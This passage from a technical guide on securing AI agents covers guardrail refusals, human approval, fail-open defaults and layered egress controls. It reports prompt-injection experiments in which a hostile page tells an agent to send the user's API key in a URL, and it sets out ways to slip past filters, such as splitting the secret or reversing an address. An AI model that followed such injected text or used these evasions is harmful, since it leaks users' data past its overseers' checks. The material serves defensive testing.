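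Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar order. According to Anthropic, the user's rules for denying a call or asking about it apply before the classifier does, and the classifier cannot override them. An operator can also have a model inspect tool results for hostile instructions. Anthropic accepts the extra delay because the logs may show nothing wrong after an attack, and notes that a small, fast model can do the inspection. For the shop, inspecting all 200 results would bring back the 400-second delay. Inspecting only text that strangers wrote, such as tickets and web pages, would add much less.

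### Refusing with and without a reason

When a check refuses a call, the agent usually tries something else. A network check gives the agent little information about why the call failed. In connection escrow, the agent gets a reset connection, which looks much like an ordinary network fault, so retrying is sensible. Microsoft warns that an agent that keeps retrying a failing tool server can overload the systems behind it, and that the Model Context Protocol has no built-in way to stop this.

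Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of telling an agent why its call was blocked. In one condition, LeanGuard returned only a notice that the call had not run. In the other, it also returned the rule the call broke and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Five models each attempted 278 customer-service tasks under both conditions.

| | Bare refusal | Refusal with a reason |
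|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refusals after which the agent repeated the same call and failed again | 30% | 22% |
| Refused actions that the agent later carried out within the rules | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without any guardrail, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks, so giving reasons made up about half of the loss. The increase in recovered actions is unlikely to be chance, but the two-point rise in completed tasks could be. When an agent recovered, it completed the task about three times in four, whether or not it was given a reason, compared with about one time in three when it didn't recover. The reason therefore helped by making recovery more common. It made no difference for the smallest model, which recovered five actions either way.

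Even with a reason, more than 90% of refused actions never went ahead, and often they shouldn't have. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 refusals by what would have fixed them:

| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A different tool, one of its own | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different values in the same call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action had already happened | 191 |
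| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

A good reason therefore includes what to do next. For call B, "use the courier's lookup tool for delivery questions" is more useful than "request denied" and safer than "the URL contains the customer's address". If hostile text is steering the agent, that last message reveals which words to disguise, and the agent could write the address backwards on its next attempt.

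LeanGuard's tests don't show how serious this risk is. In its prompt injection tests, the guardrail also gave reasons for refusals, and it allowed no call that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded, but the agent had no permission to change data, so rewording a call wouldn't have helped. The shop can limit the risk by keeping the detailed reason in its own logs and ending the attempt after a few refusals of the same kind.

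Blocking one call can also make the rest of a task fail. In LeanGuard's medical tests, the guardrail blocked agents from registering patients, and most of their later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. Agents completed 45.9% of the harmless medical tasks without the guardrail and 0.3% with it. If the shop's agent can't upload a photograph, it should still be able to file the damage report without one.

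### Changing the call

A guardrail can sometimes fix a call instead of refusing it. For example, the shop's policy replaces the filename in call C with the ticket number. The upload then goes ahead, and the agent doesn't need another model call to plan a new attempt.

LeanGuard can search for such a fix by itself, trying up to 32 edits in order of preference and returning the first one it can prove the policy allows. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent tries to spend another 70, the search can propose 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. An edit must preserve what the user wanted, and the new call still goes through the normal check.

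The search found a fix for 88 of the 252 refusals that different values could have solved, or about 5% of all refusals. It took a median of 2 ms and never more than 70 ms. Most of the fixes sent a refund to the original payment method. However, Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded calls after the tests had ended, so no agent received a fix. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the proposed call on its own, and it completed 16 of those tasks, compared with only seven of the other 66. The search thus finds fixes that successful agents also find, but whether supplying them would help remains untested.

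A guardrail can safely remove data that the recipient doesn't need, but changing the recipient is much riskier. If the shop's guardrail replaced the address in call A with the closest match in its contacts, it might pick the courier's claims desk or another company with a similar name, and then approve sending Marlow's record to the wrong place. It's better to hold the email or return it to the agent with a list of the contacts for this ticket.

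The agent should also learn about any change. If the guardrail silently removes Marlow's phone number, the agent may tell her that the courier will call.

### Asking a person

A person can settle questions that neither the rules nor the agent can, such as whether the debugging service should receive a particular log. But people don't examine every request closely. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed files, ran shell commands or used the network, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of them may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic worries that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows, and it saw signs of this within weeks.

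Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox, which cut approval requests by 84% because commands that stay inside its limits run without asking. A developer who received 50 requests a day would now receive eight. That leaves more time to read each one, but the figure doesn't measure whether people read them more carefully. Anthropic describes the sandbox as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuration.

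Experienced users let Claude Code proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt it more often while it works. Supervising an agent this way requires technical knowledge and someone to notice when it goes wrong, and an upload can finish before anyone does. Anthropic doesn't expect the office workers who use Cowork to judge a shell command, and concludes that administrators should set fixed limits for them instead of asking them for approval.

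It also matters which calls require approval. By default, a beta feature of GitLab's agent platform lets tools that read run without approval but requires it for tools that write or delete. With these defaults, the furniture shop's staff would repeatedly approve harmless changes to their own records but never be asked about call B, which only reads a page.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a block first redirects Claude to a different approach, and the user receives a request only if Claude keeps trying actions that the classifier blocks. This reduces interruptions, but the user then has to decide about an action that the classifier has already rejected several times, which the request should explain.

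Waiting for a staff member's answer can take longer than all the other checks together. If approving one email takes five minutes, that is about thirty times the rules-first budget. The agent should therefore continue with the parts of the ticket that don't depend on the answer, such as telling Marlow that the shop has received her complaint.

The wait also affects where to hold the call. A guardrail can store a call for hours before the tool runs, but a program that has already opened a connection may give up waiting. In Gopalakrishna's tests, connection escrow refused any connection without a verdict after one second, which is too little time for most people to read a request. An approval that arrived late had no effect, so the agent would have to open a new connection and ask again. An operator could set a longer limit, but it makes more sense to ask people about calls and let rules decide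 about connections.

### When the check itself fails

A check can also fail to return a verdict because its software crashes, a model doesn't respond or a database is offline. A check that fails closed then blocks the call, and one that fails open lets it through.

GitLab's sandbox fails open by default. GitLab runs some agents as automated jobs, called flows, and normally places them in a sandbox that limits network access to a list of domains. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* says that if the sandbox software is missing or lacks the system privileges it needs, the flow runs anyway and can reach any destination that its host machine can reach. The administrator's lists of allowed and blocked domains then no longer apply. The job's log includes a warning, but it is easy to miss when the job finishes successfully.

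GitLab chose this default so that flows keep running. An administrator can make the job fail instead by selecting "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which a project can't turn off. But a project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls which program runs under the sandbox's name, so the setting can't guarantee isolation there. GitLab therefore recommends limiting outbound traffic separately, for example with a firewall on the machine that runs the jobs. If call D ran in an unprotected flow, such a firewall could still stop the log.

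Connection escrow fails closed. When Gopalakrishna stopped the verifier, the system refused even connections to approved destinations. This matters most during an attack, because if the system approved connections when the verifier was too slow to answer, an attacker could flood the verifier with requests and then send the data. But while the verifier was down, the shop's agent couldn't reach the courier, the mail provider or the payment service.

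A check can also fail open by accident. Suppose the shop bans emails to anyone on a list of former suppliers, and the list fails to load. If the guardrail treats the missing list as empty, every recipient passes. LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, guards against this by treating missing or malformed data as an error, separate from a rule that doesn't match, and refusing the call. In their customer-service tests, 72 of the 1,702 stopped calls came from faults in the software that connects LeanGuard to its data, mainly in how it handled the precision of prices.

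Failing closed can also disable more than necessary. Claude Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, so if the machine didn't start, users couldn't use the product. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left code execution inside, under the same limits on files and network access. Now if the machine doesn't start, the agent can still answer the user and help find the fault.

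A check that works as intended can still break an agent. In June 2026, new projects using GitLab's default setup couldn't start flows when the sandbox was on, according to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026). A configuration change had made the flows rely on WebSockets, long-lived connections that the sandbox's proxy didn't support. The option to run without a sandbox didn't help, because the sandbox had started normally. Projects with customised setups were unaffected. Incidents like this can tempt an operator to switch a check off, so it's worth testing each change with the checks on.

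The hardest failures happen after a check has approved a call. For example, if the payment service doesn't answer, the shop doesn't know whether the refund went through. LeanGuard records an approved action before the tool runs. If the result is unknown, it treats a single-use action as already used and doesn't retry it automatically. The same rule would stop an agent from emailing customer data to a second address when the first email seemed to fail.

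The shop can apply these lessons by failing closed only for calls that could send data outside:

| What fails | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| The model that judges unclear calls doesn't answer | It holds those outbound calls for a person and lets the rules decide the rest |
| The customer database is offline | It refuses outbound calls with free text, because rules 3 to 5 have nothing to compare the text with |
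| The sandbox can't start | It turns off the shell, and the agent continues with its other tools |
| The egress proxy is down | The firewall blocks all outbound traffic, and the agent keeps working on internal records |
| Nobody answers a request for approval | The call stays on hold, and the agent finishes the parts of the ticket that don't depend on it |

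## Do several layers together protect more than the best single one?

If the shop's guardrail goes down or misclassifies a call, its proxy may still stop the leak. Security engineers call this defence in depth. A leak has to get past every check, so the stack can't miss more leaks than its best single check does. How many fewer it misses depends on how often the checks miss the same leaks.

### The Silent Egress experiment

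The most direct comparison of checks at different places is a small study, *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). It tested an agent that automatically loads a preview of any page the user mentions. Everything ran locally, including a server that produced hostile pages and another that recorded whatever the agent sent to the "attacker". The agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and its context contained an invented secret. The user always asked for a summary of a page, and the page told the agent to "verify connectivity" first by requesting a URL that contained the user's API key.

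The eBay researchers varied where on the page the instruction was, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it had to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. A request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%), compared with none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked normal, so checking only the answers would have missed nearly all of them.

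They tested defences on just one combination, with the instruction in the body of the page, no redirects and the secret sent whole.

| Defence | Agent tried to send the secret (of 30 runs) | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Rule in the prompt against following web content | 20 | 20 |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Rule and tags | 17 | 17 |
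| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter on URLs | 7 | 0 |
| Randomness (entropy) filter on URLs | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

The allowlist leaked nothing in 30 runs, while the best prompt defence let more than half of the attempts through. No combination could improve on the allowlist's result, so the experiment can't show whether several layers protect more than the best one. With only 30 runs, the allowlist's true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

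The other network results are weaker than they look. The redirect check blocks raw IP addresses, certain domain endings, and URL paths containing words such as "collect" or "steal". The tested attack used no redirects, and the paper's sample attack requests go to a path called `/collect`. An attacker could probably get past the check by renaming the path.

The two filters run after the model has written its request, so they shouldn't change how often it tries. Yet attempts fell from 30 to 7 with one filter and to 0 with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when a filter is active, but they don't explain how it would detect one. Something else may have differed between the conditions. The entropy filter blocks values that score above 4.0 bits per character, and the paper's sample key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, scores only 3.85.

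Splitting the secret into pieces cut the share of runs in which the first request leaked sensitive data from 96.7% to 26.3%, a 73% reduction. Some of that drop comes from runs in which the agent never contacted the attacker's server. It did so in 99% of runs with a whole secret but only 77% of those with a split one, probably because a small model struggles with a multi-step instruction. Among the runs that did reach the server, the share that leaked data in the first request fell from about 97% to 34%. The paper also reports a 15.8% leak rate for the first three requests, which is impossible under the paper's own definition. Those three include the first request, so the rate should be at least 26.3%.

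Lan and colleagues didn't test split secrets against the defences. But the entropy filter ignores values of ten characters or fewer, and pieces such as `SECR` and `ET_A` contain none of the keywords, so both filters would let them through. The allowlist would refuse every piece because splitting the secret doesn't change the destination.

### What carries over to newer models

The prompt results are weak evidence about current models. On the ART benchmark, single attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, compared with 67% in Lan and colleagues' tests when the prompt contained a rule. They also made the attack easy by putting the secret in the context of an agent with almost no other instructions. They expect larger models, which follow instructions more reliably, to be more vulnerable, but Anthropic's results show successive models becoming less vulnerable.

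Warning labels can also work better on a stronger model. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro refused an attack every time until its memory contained a record of an earlier successful attack. After that, 35% of attempts got through. Adding a warning label to text from memory brought refusals back to 100%. The researchers chose this test case because it showed the largest differences between agents, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

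The allowlist result carries over better to other models, because a proxy checks the hostname against its list the same way whichever model wrote the request. But the attacker's domain in this test was clearly not on the list. The same kind of allowlist let the Cowork upload through because it went to an approved domain.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a 2026 model. The closest test of combined layers is by Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda, which has its own production version of OBPE. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without written rules, and with and without OBPE. The table shows the share of runs with a security failure, which includes runs where protected data reached the model but went no further.

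| | Without OBPE | With OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| No written rules | 59.5% | 1.0% |
| Written rules | 61.9% | 0.0% |

By this measure the rules made no visible difference, but a rule can't stop a tool from returning data the agent shouldn't have. Across four models without OBPE, however, the rules cut the share of final answers that repeated a protected value word for word from 27.5% to 3.7%. Only the Sonnet tests included OBPE without the rules, so the four-model figures don't show how much the rules add to OBPE.

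They also added OBPE's controls one step at a time, with the written rules in place throughout:

| Controls | No security failure | Request fulfilled | Allowed work done safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on which records the agent gets | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Plus removing protected fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Plus masking fields and guarding changes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Plus masking sensitive patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

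Each step helped because it handled data that the earlier ones left alone. Limiting the records doesn't hide a private note inside a permitted record, and removing that note doesn't hide a password in a description the agent needs. All of these controls sit between the agent and the database, so the table shows the value of using different rules more than of checking in different places. The steps are also cumulative, so the table doesn't show what each would do alone.

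### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose three checks miss 10%, 5% and 20% of leaks. If their errors are independent, a leak that gets past one check is no more likely than any other leak to get past the next. Together, the three checks then miss 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.1%, of leaks. If they fail on the same cases, every leak that the best check misses also gets past the other two, so together they miss 5%, the same as the best check alone.

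A realistic stack probably falls somewhere in between. Suppose a quarter of leaks are hard to catch, and every miss falls in that quarter. The three checks miss 40%, 20% and 80% of the hard leaks, so their overall miss rates are still 10%, 5% and 20%. Even if their errors are independent within the hard group, the stack misses 6.4% of it, or 1.6% of all leaks.

| How the misses overlap | Missed by all three | Per 10,000 leaks |
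|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 10 |
| All within the same hard quarter | 1.6% | 160 |
| Same cases | 5% | 500 |

An attacker who learns which leaks are hard to catch will use only those and succeed 6.4% of the time, which is 64 times the rate the shop would expect from multiplying the three averages.

Researchers often measure overlap with φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no results. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both checks fail on exactly the same cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, in which φ was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure. If one check misses 10% of leaks, another misses 5%, and φ is 0.30, about 2.5% of leaks will get past both. That is five times the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent.

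Much of this overlap occurs because some attacks are harder to stop than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which also tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, found that attack difficulty accounted for 71% to 83% of the association between pairs of safeguards. Four of the seven left the model's response to nearly every attack unchanged, so they added almost no protection. These figures may not apply to checks on tool calls, but overlap also affects the earlier estimate that 1.2% of attacks would get past both a written policy and Shang and colleagues' guard model. If the two fail on the same requests, the figure could be as high as 8.2%, the guard's own miss rate.

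### What makes checks fail together

Checks that use the same information tend to make the same mistakes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* found that pairs of language models judging agents' actions err together, and it cites earlier work that found correlated errors even between models from different vendors. If a customer's message misleads one model into thinking she agreed to share her address, a second model that reads the same message may be misled too.

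Layers that use rules in code can also miss the same leaks. If the shop's guardrail and proxy use the same decoding software, text it can't decode, such as Marlow's address written backwards, gets past both. If both search for the address in the shop's database, neither will recognise a new address that she gives in her message. Two filters that examine one request at a time will both miss a secret split across four requests. And if someone copies the guardrail's allowlist to the proxy, a mistaken entry lets data through both.

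Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes won't coincide. Knight and Leveson's experiments showed that the teams' errors were not independent.

Checks that use different information are more likely to fail separately. In call D, an attacker has to encrypt the log to get past a proxy's search for the key, and also send it through an approved site to get past the allowlist. Credential injection adds a third protection by keeping the key out of the log.

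For each leak, the shop also has to count only the layers that can stop it. In call A, only a list of permitted recipients catches the typo, however many other layers the shop installs.

### Network or tool boundary

Tran and colleagues argue for enforcement in the network. They rely on a classic principle of network design, that a function belongs in the endpoints only if they alone can carry it out completely. Because an attacker can manipulate the agent, Tran and colleagues place enforcement outside it.

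NVIDIA's security testers argue in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that attackers often get around checks on a coding agent's tool calls by calling a forbidden tool through an approved one. They say limits set by the operating system still cover these indirect calls.

Millstone and colleagues would instead put the check at the tool boundary, where software can identify which record and field the agent has requested. If the agent's password covers both the right project and the wrong one, the database will treat a request to read either as valid. A check at the tool boundary can also remove private data before the model receives it, which a check on outgoing traffic can't do.

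A third group combines both with defences in the model. Maiti describes four layers for a healthcare company's agents: isolation from the host machine, a separate program that holds the credentials, limits on network destinations, and labels and rules in the prompt. Maiti, who also runs a security company, calls the prompt layer the most brittle. The healthcare company had not finished migrating to the full design when he described it, and he gives no attack rates for the separate layers. Anthropic also combines training with limits on what its agents can reach.

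These positions differ less than they seem to. The sidecar that Tran and colleagues propose intercepts tool calls and file access as well as network traffic, and none of these researchers would rely on the model alone. They differ mainly in the kind of agent they have in mind. An agent that writes and runs its own code can open connections that bypass tool checks, whereas one that only updates customer records acts only through known tools, often at approved destinations.

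Few studies compare the approaches directly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026), a survey of 39 papers, found only one on network egress control, a design for filtering messages between agents. No paper in the survey tested isolation and access control against each other on the same attacks, so it isn't known whether one can replace the other or whether they work better together. The search wasn't exhaustive, and the egress category omits Silent Egress, which appeared five months before the survey.

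### Two layered designs

NVIDIA's guidance divides controls into mandatory and recommended ones. Three are mandatory:

- The operator blocks network connections except to known destinations, so that an agent can't simply send a file out.
- The agent can't write files outside its working folder. Otherwise it could change a settings file such as `~/.gitconfig` so that other programs send their data to an attacker's address.
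- The agent can't change its own configuration files, wherever they are. These files can define hooks and MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox.

The last two prevent an attacker from using one program to get around the limits on another. The recommended controls include blocking reads outside the working folder, running the agent in a virtual machine, injecting credentials, and clearing out old sandboxes so that secrets don't build up in them. NVIDIA also recommends requiring a new approval each time an action would break the isolation.

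*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes seven layers of protection for agents that manage Kubernetes systems. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. Its main defenses against exfiltration are network limits and keeping secrets out of the model's context, supported by identity controls, a gateway that checks tool calls, and monitoring. The agent can connect only to that gateway, the model provider, and a DNS server.

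The design deliberately repeats some rules. The gateway blocks a harmful change early, when it can identify the user and task. The Kubernetes server then applies an overlapping rule, which still works if the agent bypasses the gateway. The shop could do the same by checking recipients in both the guardrail and the email tool.

The paper reports no measurements. Its sample network policy limits connections to named hosts but lets the agent look up any hostname, so data can still leave through DNS queries.

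### What more layers cost

Adding independent checks reduces missed leaks but increases wrong refusals. If three independent checks each wrongly block 2% of legitimate calls, together they block 5.9%. In a batch with 20 outbound calls, the chance of at least one wrong refusal rises from 33% with one check to 70% with three. If the checks wrongly block the same calls, the total stays at 2%, but they probably miss the same leaks too.

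Added controls can also reduce how much work an agent completes. In OBPE's stepwise test, the share of requests the agent fulfilled fell from 75.1% to 66.2% as controls accumulated, though more of the completed work was safe. A model that reviewed the agent's text after each task required 930 extra model calls and still left a security failure in 58.6% of Sonnet's runs, while full OBPE left none. That measure puts the reviewer at a disadvantage because it can withhold an answer but can't undo what the tools have already done.

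Every layer also needs maintenance. When the courier changes its booking site, the shop may have to update the guardrail, the proxy and the firewall, and an error in any of them stops deliveries. Maiti found different software versions and security settings across the company's nine agents, including one whose startup file contained 12 API keys. Some layers also add risks, because an attacker who breaks into the policy software or an inspecting proxy gains whatever access it has. Delay is usually a smaller problem, provided most layers use fixed rules.

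### Testing a stack with dummy secrets

Published miss rates don't show how an organization's own checks overlap, but the organization can measure the overlap with planted secrets. It should do so in a separate test system, because the procedure involves turning protections off.

1. Create an invented customer and an API key that unlocks nothing. Use new values for each test, so that a leaked value identifies the run it came from.
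2. Set up a website, a mailbox and a DNS server that the shop controls, to play the attacker. Count a leak when a dummy value arrives there, whether it is whole, encoded or in pieces.
3. Run the attack with every layer off. If no value arrives, the attack doesn't work and can't test anything.
4. Turn on one layer at a time, then all of them, then all but one.
5. For each run, record whether the agent tried to send the value and which layer stopped it.
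6. Run ordinary tasks under the same settings and count the wrong refusals.

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) uses a small version of this design, with four copies of a test server. One has no defences, two have a different kind each, and one has both kinds. Turning on a layer alone shows what it can stop, while turning it off with the others still on shows whether another layer stops the same leak.

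For call D with the command hidden in a script, the shop might expect these results:

| Switched off | What should still stop the dummy key |
|---|---|
| Model's instructions | The allowlist refuses the debugging service |
| Guardrail | The allowlist, as before |
| Allowlist | The proxy's content scan, if the key matches a pattern |
| Content scan | The allowlist |
| Whole proxy | Only a firewall that blocks all direct traffic |

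The last row is a reason to test whole components as well as rules. If the allowlist and the content scan both run in the proxy, a proxy crash disables both layers.

The tests also have to make sure an attack reaches each layer. If the model refuses every time, the guardrail and proxy stay untested. Podala Narasimha suggests disabling the layers above each check to confirm that it works by itself. The shop can go further and skip the model by sending the forbidden call straight to the guardrail and running the script directly in the sandbox. This also avoids the problem in Silent Egress, where the number of attempts changed with the defence.

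In *The Framing Gap*, the tool that could leak the secret only recorded its arguments and never opened a connection. A simulated tool like this is safe and can test the model or a guardrail, but it can't test a proxy, because there is no traffic to inspect.

If no leak occurs in n runs, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true leak rate is below about 3/n. Thirty clean runs therefore rule out only rates above roughly 10%, and showing that a stack's leak rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Fixed rules need fewer repetitions because they return the same verdict for the same input, so the shop can use the remaining runs to test different disguises and routes.

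Reading the configuration doesn't replace these tests. LatticeFlow's *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)* describes an automated check that looks for an allowlist in an agent's network settings but doesn't verify that the system enforces it. The layers can also differ between modes of the same product. According to *Security threats in agentic systems*, GitLab's sandbox applies to flows but not to agents in a code editor or on the command line, so a test of one mode doesn't cover the others.
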